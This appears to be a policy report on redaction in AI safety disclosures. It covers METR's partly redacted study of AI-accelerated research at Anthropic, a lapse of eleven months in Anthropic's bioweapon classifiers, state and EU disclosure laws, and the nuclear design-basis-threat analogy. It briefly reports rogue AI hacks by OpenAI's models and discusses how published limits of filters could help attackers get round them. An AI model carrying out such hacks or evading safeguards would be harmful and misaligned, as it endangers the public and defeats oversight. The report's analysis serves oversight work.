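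METR also had to estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably been important in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. At twice the old speed, Anthropic would gain an extra year of ordinary progress every year, and about 0.8 years of that would be due to AI. METR calls its estimate of AI's share substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

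### Whether Anthropic has crossed the line

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compared METR's findings with the wording of the threshold and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted text. Cotra also reports that Anthropic wrote in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

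Outsiders can have this argument only because Anthropic published a definite threshold. They can also see a weakness in Cotra's reading. METR compared recent progress with the average for March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year on average in the earlier period, by 12 points a year in its fastest long stretch, and by 19 points a year now. Progress would then be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest earlier rate. According to Brinsa, a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is.

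Cotra also works out how much AI would have to speed up individual researchers to double overall progress. In Anthropic's own example, effective compute has to grow 81-fold in a year. If computing power still grows only threefold, the methods have to improve 27-fold, or 3 × 3 × 3, which is three ordinary years of improvement. Cotra puts this factor at about two to three. Finding better methods takes both labour *L* and computing power for experiments *C*, and in Cotra's simple model they matter equally:

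$$\text{rate of improvement} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

If *C* follows its usual path, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra guesses that it takes about ten times as much today.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. The agreement is weak evidence, because METR treated the polls as very loose and had criticised Anthropic's February survey for similar reasons. Cotra's model also depends on how far a shortage of computing power for experiments limits research, and readers can't see METR's analysis of such bottlenecks.

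### The evidence that METR could not publish

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that wasn't already public, though METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information.

METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, either in the table or in the text, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information. Readers can therefore see which conclusions rest on missing evidence, as Cotra and Mowshowitz did for the causes of the acceleration and the bottlenecks.

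| Question | What readers can see | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is progress? | The index, its uncertainty and the scores of unreleased models | A wide range of other evidence for the acceleration |
| How much of this is due to AI? | METR's estimate of about 80%, and some remarks by staff | Important reasons for the estimate |
| Will the acceleration continue? | METR found no bottleneck that would prevent it | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

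The gaps are worst in the last two rows. Outsiders can dispute the speed of progress by choosing different models or assumptions, but they can't dispute its cause this way, which the threshold depends on, or the bottlenecks, which matter most for what happens next.

METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. This makes METR's summary less reassuring. The public has to rely on METR's judgement, in METR's words, "much more than would be ideal".

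Redactions on this scale aren't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four developers, including Anthropic, and METR could state that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. That study was about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, but how fast a company is improving its models is much closer to its trade secrets.

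### A commercial reason that is also a safety reason

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly about intellectual property. But if rapid progress is dangerous, as Anthropic believes, helping rivals speed up would also increase the danger to the public.

The argument is plausible for some of the evidence. Rival developers have the staff and computers to use a new training technique within weeks, so they fit Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" of readers who can apply knowledge they have not yet discovered. An analysis showing which bottlenecks no longer slowed Anthropic's research, and why, might save them months of failed experiments.

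The safety argument for redaction is much weaker for evidence that contains only results. A rival who saw a graph of internal scores would learn that faster progress is possible, which is an idea hazard in Bostrom's sense, but METR has already revealed that in its public conclusion. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence contains only results. They also have reason to be suspicious, because the redactions protect Anthropic's commercial position whether or not they make anyone safer. METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

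Brinsa quotes a response from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. As responsible scaling officer, he also helps decide whether a risk report is significantly redacted. The rule on significant redaction doesn't cover METR's study, which isn't a risk report, but a study that omits most of its best evidence would come close to fitting the definition.

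### Redactions about weapons

Anthropic's reasons for redacting material about weapons are easier to accept. It may withhold information that someone could exploit to cause harm, and in its 2025 pilot the first reason for removing text was that it would directly increase the risk of misuse. A laboratory procedure or a working way around the company's filters would clearly qualify.

Readers also lose less when such details are missing. The February summary names the models that Anthropic assessed, lists the main safeguards, and gives the company's judgement that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help a well-resourced team make new kinds of weapons. A biologist could dispute that judgement using public research and tests such as SecureBio's, without seeing any protocols. But nobody outside Anthropic can measure how fast its unreleased models are improving unless the company shares the scores.

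Commercial redactions can also expire sooner than safety redactions. A training technique stops being a secret once rivals discover it. Anthropic could therefore set a date, perhaps a year or two away, for publishing most of what it removed from METR's study, though it could not safely do the same for a weapons protocol.

Even a properly marked redaction can hint at what was removed. The contents page of the February report lists one entry only as "[Appendix redacted]", between an appendix on levels of protection and one on the security of model weights, so its subject may well be a safeguard. That hint is harmless, but a company that wants to conceal a subject completely would have to move the entry as well as remove its title.

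### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic also admitted in the August report that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025, when it first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026. The classifiers are automatic filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the total, which averages about 400,000 conversations a day.

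Anthropic published its February report in the middle of this period, before it had noticed the gap. The report listed real-time classifiers among the company's protections and rated the risk from existing kinds of weapons "very low but not negligible". After noticing the gap, Anthropic raised its risk rating, though *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the rating still did not go above "low".

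The disclosure provides accountability by showing that the promised response did not follow for one group of users for eleven months. Readers learn this from the dates, the number of conversations and the name of the safeguard. They don't need the prompts or answers, the only parts that might have helped someone make a weapon.

An attacker gains very little from the admission because the gap closed in April and the report didn't appear until August. The report might encourage someone to look for other groups whose conversations escape the filters, which is a small attention hazard. Anthropic can reduce that hazard by checking every such group before it publishes. It could also safely publish the number of conversations that the filters would have blocked. Readers would learn more about the harm from that number than from the total.

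The policy makes such admissions more likely because it requires Anthropic to report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had described. But Anthropic can report only the cases it has found. The people who wrote the February report did not know about the gap, so readers could not have discovered it even from an unredacted copy. Finding it required someone to check whether the filters were running.

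### Publishing evidence or admitting evaluators

In September, before METR finished its study, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI systems are too vague to verify, so investigators should act less like auditors and more like scientists, who form hypotheses and gather evidence for and against them. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could examine the evidence themselves instead of relying on the investigators' judgement on difficult questions.

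Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from rapid progress than the companies' employees, could join the debate. The public could tell good evaluators from bad ones, so it would be harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

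Anthropic relies more on access, and its policy is to let outside reviewers see nearly everything. It hopes their judgements will "carry significant weight" with the public and its own employees. It calls this an experiment because such work has no well-established organisations or procedures. METR's eleven weeks at the company went further, since an embedded evaluator can interview researchers and ask for data that no report contains.

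The results support this approach. Without METR's access, the public would have only Anthropic's statement that research was not yet twice as fast. METR also seems to have changed its mind because of what it saw. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so its estimate of a roughly twofold speedup is unlikely to reflect a prior belief. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's systems might also have found the gap in the classifiers, which published arguments would not have exposed.

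But METR's study also illustrates Cotra's worry. Its evidence was ambiguous and its team disagreed, which is when other experts most need to see the evidence for themselves. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, whereas the earlier proposal for embedded assessments would give companies only a narrow right to redact. METR could only report the effect of the redactions.

Cotra and Anthropic disagree mainly about what rivals would learn. Cotra sees a benefit in competitors being able to copy a company's methods, while Anthropic sees a harm. Both can be right, because Cotra is thinking mostly of methods for training and monitoring safe models, and Anthropic is worried about methods for building stronger ones. A company could publish much more about its safety methods without revealing how to build stronger models. Evidence about the speed of AI research is harder to divide this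 way, but Anthropic could still publish estimates, degrees of confidence and the evaluators' disagreements while withholding the techniques.

More people could also see the evidence in confidence. If a second group of evaluators read the same material and made its own estimate, readers would no longer depend on one team's judgement. Legislators could ask for access, and Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

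On November 27, a committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly accepted METR's conclusions and called the findings serious, but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that this made METR's work hard for others to verify, and described it as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

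## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

Companies wrote the redaction rules described so far and can change them. California, New York and the European Union have also set rules for what developers must publish and what they may remove. The two American laws require developers to publish their thresholds, but officials see little that the public can't. The European rules require developers to disclose almost everything to officials but only a summary to the public.

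### Where the rules stand in December 2026

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

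New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its whole text with California's. The compromise adopted much of California's wording but kept several provisions of the original bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Hochul signed the amendments in March (MLex, *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law*, 2026). The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) covers companies of the same size as California's law does, and its redaction clause is almost the same.

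The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Code's chapter on safety and security, which concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. A company can withdraw its signature at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Act would still apply to it. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission gains the power to request information, examine models and recall them. Companies send their reports to the Commission's AI Office.

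### The six parts under each set of rules

| Part | California and New York: public | EU Code: AI Office | EU Code: public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Set by law: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by unsupervised models; models that evade control | Four named risks (the same weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation) and any others the developer identifies | The four risks, named in the Code itself |
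| Actor class | Not mentioned | No separate requirement, but the developer reports the results of its threat modelling | Not mentioned |
| Severity level | Set by law: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The developer's own estimate; the Code gives no figure | Only as part of a high-level summary |
| Rationale | Not required for a threshold, but required for a material change to the framework | A justification of the risk tiers | May be left out of the summary |
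| Evaluation design | How the developer assesses its thresholds, with summaries of its assessments and their results | A full account of the tests, scoring and elicitation | A high-level description of the results |
| Task specifics | Not mentioned | A description of the tasks and at least five random samples from each relevant test | Not mentioned |

New York requires more detail than California. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" its thresholds, while the RAISE Act requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law expressly requires the developer to state the score that counts as crossing a threshold, though a description without one would be hard to defend as detailed.

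Both American laws set the severity level in their definition of "catastrophic risk". The deaths, injuries or damage must come from a single incident, and the risk must be "foreseeable and material", but neither law defines that as a probability. The version of the RAISE bill introduced in the New York State Senate in March 2025 was less strict, starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries.

The legal threshold of fifty casualties is far below the thresholds some companies use. A weapon that could kill 200 people would meet the legal definition, but OpenAI's framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands. Because the figure is in the statute, an outsider can ask the company how its thresholds would catch a model that helps with a smaller attack.

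The definition also sets part of the baseline by excluding information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form, as long as the source isn't another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion to dismiss a dangerous answer on the grounds that a rival's model already gives it.

The American definition of cyber risk covers only attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. In the power-grid example, people plan the attack and the model supplies expertise, so SB 53 might not require the developer to publish that threshold. The EU Code does cover models that make large cyberattacks easier for malicious people.

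The Code requires much more information about the rationale for a threshold than either state does. A developer must explain how its tiers keep each risk acceptable, and include a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. Before releasing a model, it must describe the conditions under which its argument for safety would no longer hold. Most of this would help outsiders judge whether a threshold is in the right place, and little of it would help an attacker, but the developer does not have to give it to anyone except the AI Office.

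The California and New York laws are better than the EU's Code for detecting when a developer has moved a threshold for convenience. Both require the developer to publish the new version of its framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Neither sets a minimum length for the justification, so one as short as Anthropic's in May for rewriting its upper weapons threshold might be enough. The Code requires a dated changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, but developers can leave it out of the public summary.

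### What developers may remove

| | California and New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, and compliance with federal or state law | Keeping safety and security measures effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer describe and justify a redaction? | Yes, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow | No |
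| How long must it keep the full text? | Five years | Ten years after release, for detailed records of a model's tests and safeguards |
| Which authority may see the full text? | None named | The AI Office |

The Code doesn't list public safety in general as a ground for withholding information. Neither of its grounds clearly covers a dangerous laboratory procedure, which isn't a safeguard and may not be commercially sensitive. This hardly matters in practice, because the developer has to publish only a summary and can leave the procedure out.

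Unlike the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul in 2024, these rules don't make a company weigh its commercial interests against the public's. As quoted in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025), the commitments allowed a company to withhold commercial information if publishing it would do harm "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Under the American laws, a redaction only has to be necessary to protect a trade secret, so a company could withhold a secret of little value even if it were the best evidence that a model had crossed a threshold.

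Five years is also a fairly short time to keep the only full copy. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), a stronger bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol for as long as the model was available.

### One hazardous paragraph under three sets of rules

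Suppose a developer writes a biological weapons threshold that contains all six parts. One paragraph names a pathogen and describes the laboratory task that testers gave the model. The developer removes that paragraph before publishing the threshold.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | The threshold, with a note that the developer removed a task description for public safety | The same, probably with more detail about the testing | A summary, possibly with no sign that anything is missing |
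| The regulator | The public version | The public version, unless new rules require more | The whole document, and later some samples from the test |
| A court | The paragraph, if the Attorney General sues and obtains it as evidence | The same | Probably the paragraph, if the developer challenges a Commission decision that relied on it |

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, gets summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, usually every three months, but it doesn't get a private copy of the framework. The Attorney General enforces the law and could seek the redacted paragraph in a lawsuit. An employee who works on these risks could also report an unlawful redaction to the Attorney General, and SB 53 forbids the company to retaliate.

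New York's law creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to carry it out. The office may make rules that require developers to send it their frameworks, but the law doesn't specify whether those copies would be unredacted.

In the European Union, the developer must give the AI Office the full framework within five business days of approving it. The developer normally also has to submit a report on each model by the time it releases the model, and may redact the report only where national security laws require it. The report includes the random samples, with the model's answers, so the AI Office could receive more hazardous material than the original paragraph contained.

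Five samples are not many for checking a test. If 10% of the answers contain a scoring error, the chance that at least one of five random samples has an error is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

With 30 samples, the chance rises to about 96%. The AI Office can ask for a larger number, and it should do so for an important test.

The result in the American states depends on how the developer organises its files. SB 53 requires a developer to explain any redactions in the documents it publishes to comply with the law. If the developer had kept the hazardous paragraph in a separate internal file, it would probably have had nothing to redact, so readers would see no note and the five-year rule wouldn't apply. That is harmless for a laboratory task that nobody should publish, but a developer could hide the score that counts as crossing the threshold in the same way. New York's demand for detail makes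 it harder to hide the score.

### What the public learns about the regulator's judgement

Officials in California and New York don't approve developers' thresholds, so they publish no reasons for approval. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must write a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about safety incidents. New York's report starts a year later and may include anything the state's office considers relevant to the safety of these models, so the office could comment on thresholds but doesn't have to.

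The AI Office assesses whether developers comply with the AI Act, but the Code doesn't require it to publish its conclusions or its reasons for accepting a threshold. Confidentiality rules in the Act also protect what developers send to the office. If the office reads a framework and announces nothing, the public can't tell whether it was satisfied, asked for changes in private or hasn't finished its review. The US nuclear regulator, by contrast, publishes a general rule about the attacks that power plants must withstand and keeps the details secret.

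The AI Office could safely publish the date it finished reviewing each framework, whether it found the tiers measurable, and whether it asked for changes. It could also give its reasons in general terms, since an attacker would gain nothing from knowing that officials considered a tier too vague.

For now, outside evaluators may tell the public more than the regulator does. The Code requires developers to give some evaluators free access to released models. A developer can't delay publication of these evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

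### Complaints that the rules are too loose

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce the law. This is a particular problem for redactions, because the Attorney General would have to suspect a wrongful redaction without having read the removed passage. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company with these duties. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

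Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes amendments to an earlier draft under which developers would have had to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and record what they did in response. That requirement was dropped. The final law requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, which may not make clear whether a model exceeded a threshold.

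Officials may also not hear about events that cast doubt on a threshold. Most incidents that developers must report under SB 53 involve death, injury or a catastrophe. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover this year's hack by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake.

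The complaint in Europe is that companies publish too little. ODI's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* calls for the Code to include public reporting for people other than policymakers. The Code requires companies to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, which gives them a lot of discretion over whether to publish one.

GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, gives the main defence of SB 53. It argues that early rules may be bad because AI changes so quickly, but that waiting is dangerous too. California therefore lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. This is a reasonable way to learn what stricter rules should contain, but it works badly for redacted evidence, because no government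 body routinely sees that evidence under SB 53.

### Complaints that the rules expose too much

Industry groups including TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to a later analysis by the California State Assembly. Legislators accepted part of the argument for secrecy by exempting incident reports and summaries about internal use from the state's public records law, on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The frameworks remain public, but neither California nor New York requires them to contain task specifics, and developers may redact anything hazardous, so publishing the frameworks should give an attacker almost no extra help.

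The worry is more justified in Europe, where developers may have to disclose hazardous test samples to the AI Office, along with new training techniques and model designs that change the risks. These techniques and designs are close to the material that Anthropic removed from METR's study because it could speed up rivals. The AI Office will hold such information about several companies, so a thief could gain more by breaking into it than into any one company.

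Samwald and colleagues' Code partly addresses this. Developers can send reports through a secure channel that the AI Office chooses, and the Code suggests a summary of the main features for new model designs. Officials also need to see test tasks to judge whether they measure the right danger. These are good reasons to let the AI Office see the samples, but they don't justify storing all of them. For the most hazardous tests, officials could read the samples at the company and keep only their notes, though the Code would need a change to allow this.

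### Checking the redactions

A New York bill would require each large developer to hire an outside verifier every year to read its unredacted documents and judge whether each redaction meets the legal conditions. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in May 2026, and the Senate sent it to a committee (New York State Senate, 2026). The verifier would publish a summary, and state officials could inspect the full report on request. Developers could choose their own verifiers until 2029, when the state would begin to require accredited ones.

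California is considering something similar. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop recommendations on mandatory independent verification and on auditors who work inside companies. The state announced its next steps on November 18 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). For now, a California law on accredited auditors lets developers decide whether to hire one.

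In June, Anthropic proposed federal rules in *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would let developers redact on much the same grounds as SB 53, but only as far as necessary. Developers would have to note the nature of each redaction, but not justify it. An independent evaluator would read the full text and publish a view on whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered. The proposal doesn't expressly give the full text to the government agency that would enforce the rules.

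Under the proposal, developers would publish a risk report every six months. Readers of the redacted version should be able to follow most of its reasoning and reach "a similar overall conclusion about the level of risk" to someone with all the information. Neither state has such a standard. It is a good one because a company couldn't meet it merely by labelling every redaction.

Anthropic's own August report might well have passed this test, since METR agreed that the risk was low, but the public version didn't show how close the company was to its threshold for automated research. A better test would be whether readers could reach a similar conclusion about each threshold as well as about the overall risk.

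Anthropic's proposal also omits thresholds from its list of what a safety framework must contain at a minimum. The list includes the developer's tests and safeguards, but not the level of ability at which stronger safeguards apply. Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws in place unless it passes federal rules at least as strong as the strongest in the proposal. If Congress enacted the proposal as written and displaced SB 53, California law would no longer require developers to publish their thresholds.

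## The attack that US nuclear plants must be able to repel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, has set a partly secret threshold since the late 1970s. This "design basis threat" is the attack that a plant's own guards must be able to defend against. The published regulations describe it in general terms, but only people with clearance and a need to know can read the rest.

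The design basis threat, like an AI capability threshold, sets a level of danger in advance and requires defences to match, but it describes the capabilities of attackers rather than those of a model. Each plant writes a security plan to defend against this threat. The NRC approves the plan and tests it with mock attacks.

### What the rule makes public

The public description of this attack is in section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*. It covers sabotage, which is the main concern for power plants, and the theft of material usable in a nuclear weapon. The attackers are well trained and willing to kill or be killed. They may split into several groups and have help from an insider. The text also lists broad types of equipment, such as automatic weapons, explosives, boats and vehicle bombs, and includes cyberattacks.

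The regulation doesn't give the number of attackers, the size of the bombs or the exact weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced most of the current wording, says these details are in "adversary characteristics documents". Some of their contents are classified, and some are Safeguards Information, a lower category of protected material about plant security.

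| Part | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Sabotage that could expose the public to radiation; theft of weapons material | Nothing |
| Actor class | Training, determination, inside help and the ability to split up | The number of attackers |
| Severity level | Danger to public health and safety, without a figure | No figure that outsiders know of |
| Rationale | The general principle, and the method for choosing the number of attackers | The intelligence and most of the engineering studies |
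| Evaluation design | Mock attacks at each site, with a public summary every year | Detailed results |
| Task specifics | Broad types of weapon and vehicle | Exact weapons, bomb sizes, targets and site plans |

The published rationale is more detailed than the table suggests. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2007) describes how its staff chose the number of attackers. They analysed the size of the groups in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few unusually large ones. They also studied terrorists' training manuals and the small number of attacks on protected sites. A statistician could criticise this method without knowing the number it produced.

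AI companies treat actor class in almost the opposite way. Anthropic, for example, publishes how much money and training its hypothetical weapons builders have, while the NRC treats the size of its hypothetical attacking force as one of its most sensitive facts.

### When a number states the limit of the defence

The NRC says its rule describes the largest adversary that it believes private guards can reasonably be expected to resist. Anyone who knew the number of attackers in the rule would therefore have an idea of how many it would take to overwhelm the guards. The size of a terrorist group isn't dangerous information in itself, because past attacks are public knowledge and a group knows its own size.

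A hypothetical warehouse robbery shows how much this could matter. A gang knows that the guards can stop at most 4, 8 or 12 robbers, and thinks each limit is equally likely. The robbery succeeds if the gang exceeds the limit by at least one person. Each recruit has a 5% chance of giving the plan away, so the plan of a gang of *k* people stays secret with probability 0.95 to the power *k*.

| Gang size | Chance of staying secret | Chance of being large enough | Chance of success |
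|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 1 in 3 | 26% |
| 9 | 63% | 2 in 3 | 42% |
| 13 | 51% | Certain | 51% |

Without more information, the gang should recruit 13 people. If it learns that the limit is 4, it needs only 5 people, and its chance of success rises from 51% to 77%. If it learns that the limit is 12, it still needs 13 and gains nothing. In this example, publishing the limit helps the gang only if the guards are weaker than it feared.

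A regulator might therefore want to publish the number when it is high, to deter attackers. But if it published only high numbers, attackers could infer that the other defences were weak. The same problem arises when AI developers leave out example questions only after alarming results.

Edward McGaffigan, one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five commissioners, argues that the plants' roughly 8,000 guards could probably handle a larger attack than the secret one they must defeat with high assurance. In the voting record for the rule, *Final Rulemaking to Revise 10 CFR 73.1, Design Basis Threat (DBT) Requirements* (2007), he writes that the secret threat "in no way reflects the limits" of what the plants can cope with.

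The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was less confident. Its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) concluded that a plant's ability to resist an attack essentially depends on how similar the attack is to the one its security was designed for. McGaffigan is right that the number is a minimum, but it would still help an attacker by showing where the regulator's high assurance ends.

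The 2007 rule also removed some hints about the limit. It changed "up to and including" a certain type of weapon, which suggests a maximum, to just "including". The NRC also deleted "several persons" and "small group" from its description of the attackers. Its stated reasons were flexibility and clarity, not secrecy. But the vaguer wording lets the NRC change the secret details without changing the public text, so outsiders can't tell whether it has relaxed them for convenience.

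The details of this attack haven't always stayed secret. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, it was well known that the 1990s version consisted of three attackers and one insider who supplied only information. The NRC has since raised the number of attackers.

### AI thresholds that state a limit

Anthropic's lower weapons threshold describes the people a model might help, which doesn't show them how to get past the company's filters. But if Anthropic said it had built the filters to stop those people and nobody more skilled, experienced biologists would learn that the filters might not stop them, and novices would learn to recruit experienced biologists.

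The danger of such a statement depends partly on whether attackers can act on it. If a developer says that its security can't keep out a national intelligence service, a criminal gang can't gain the abilities of one, and the intelligence services probably assume as much already. But if the developer says that its filters withstood 40 hours of attempts by an expert, a gang could decide to pay an expert for 60 hours.

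Whether a limit can be published safely also depends on how easily attackers could find it themselves. Anyone can try to get past the filters on a released model, and the worst consequence of failing may be a banned account. People who attack a nuclear plant are unlikely to get a second chance. Stealing a model's weights is more like attacking a plant, because a failed attempt could alert the company. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to keep quiet about the limits of their security than about those of their filters.

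Some limits are safe to publish. The NRC says publicly that it doesn't expect plant guards to shoot down aircraft. This tells attackers very little, because everyone knows that private guards don't have anti-aircraft missiles. The military and the aviation authorities are responsible for that threat, but if an AI developer announces a gap in its safeguards, there may be nobody else to cover it.

But outsiders need to know whether the safeguards cover everyone the threshold is about. If a threshold concerns well-funded expert teams and the safeguards stop only novices, the safeguards are inadequate. The developer could publish the kinds of attacker its safeguards are meant to stop, keep private any measured limits, such as how many hours the safeguards can resist an attack, and ask an outside reviewer to confirm that these attackers match the ones the threshold covers. If they don't match,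 the developer should fix the safeguards before publicly describing the gap.

### How outsiders contested the rule

In April 2003 the NRC strengthened the design basis threat by sending secret orders to the plants. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, a community group in California, sued because the NRC had not followed the procedures for changing a public rule. The case ended without a decision when the NRC agreed to follow those procedures. In 2005 Congress also ordered the NRC to revise the rule and to consider twelve factors, including attacks from the air.

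The NRC received 919 comments on its draft, nearly all from individuals, and the comments improved the public text. The NRC agreed with one commenter and added cyberattacks to the rule. Others complained that the phrase "one or more teams" would let a plant prepare for only a single team, so the NRC specified that plants must be ready for both one group and several.

The argument about the number of attackers was less productive. Some commenters wanted plants to be able to resist 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, 2001. The NRC replied that an official terrorism report had counted four separate hijackings, not one attack by 19 people, though it acknowledged the FBI had treated them as a single act. It also maintained that people could comment usefully on the number without knowing the NRC's secret figure. Commenters could propose a figure, but they couldn't check whether the NRC's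 choice followed from its evidence.

Critics also accused the NRC of making rules in secret. It had shown drafts of the protected documents to the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main association, and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, but not to citizens' groups. The NRC answered that the association and the two states had clearance and needed the information. It also said that the documents were only guidance and that the public rule contained all the binding requirements. That may answer the legal objection, but the mock attacks use the secret numbers, so a plant can't prepare for them from the public rule alone.

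In about 820 of the comments, people called for reactors to be protected from aircraft by "beamhenges", which are shields of steel beams and cables, or something similar. The NRC refused, arguing that stopping an aircraft was a job for the military and other federal agencies, and that plants had already taken steps to limit the damage. It had also studied a few plants in detail and found that a crash was unlikely to both damage the reactor core and release enough radioactivity to affect public health.

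### The court's decision

Public Citizen and Mothers for Peace sued again, and New York State joined them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their case in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), with one of the three judges partly dissenting. The court had to decide whether the NRC had acted arbitrarily or unlawfully, not whether it had made the best choice.

The majority accepted that the rule should cover only attacks that private guards could reasonably be expected to fight. Guards can confront people who arrive in a truck, but an aircraft used as a weapon is more like a missile. The law requires "adequate protection", which allows some risk, and the NRC could rely partly on other agencies to provide it. Congress had told the NRC to consider air attacks but had not required the rule to cover them.

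The groups also objected that the NRC had relied on information the public couldn't see. All three judges rejected this argument because federal law allows the NRC to protect such information.

Judge Sidney Thomas dissented on air attacks. The public record contained several studies, some commissioned by the NRC, that found a crash could cause serious damage. The NRC had not rebutted or even mentioned them. Thomas noted that the judges had to "accept on faith" that the secret studies supported the NRC, because the agency hadn't offered the court even redacted copies for private review.

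This part of the case is the most useful for AI thresholds. The NRC could have kept the engineering details secret and still explained in general terms why it disagreed with the public studies. It could also have let the judges read its own studies. If a court sees neither the regulator's evidence nor its answer to contrary evidence, it can check little more than whether the regulator followed the rules.

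The NRC addressed aircraft in separate rules. In February 2009, before the judgment, it announced that designers of new reactors would have to assess the effects of a large aircraft crashing into them. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014) reports that a March 2009 rule required reactors to have procedures for responding to aircraft threats.

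### What auditors with access found

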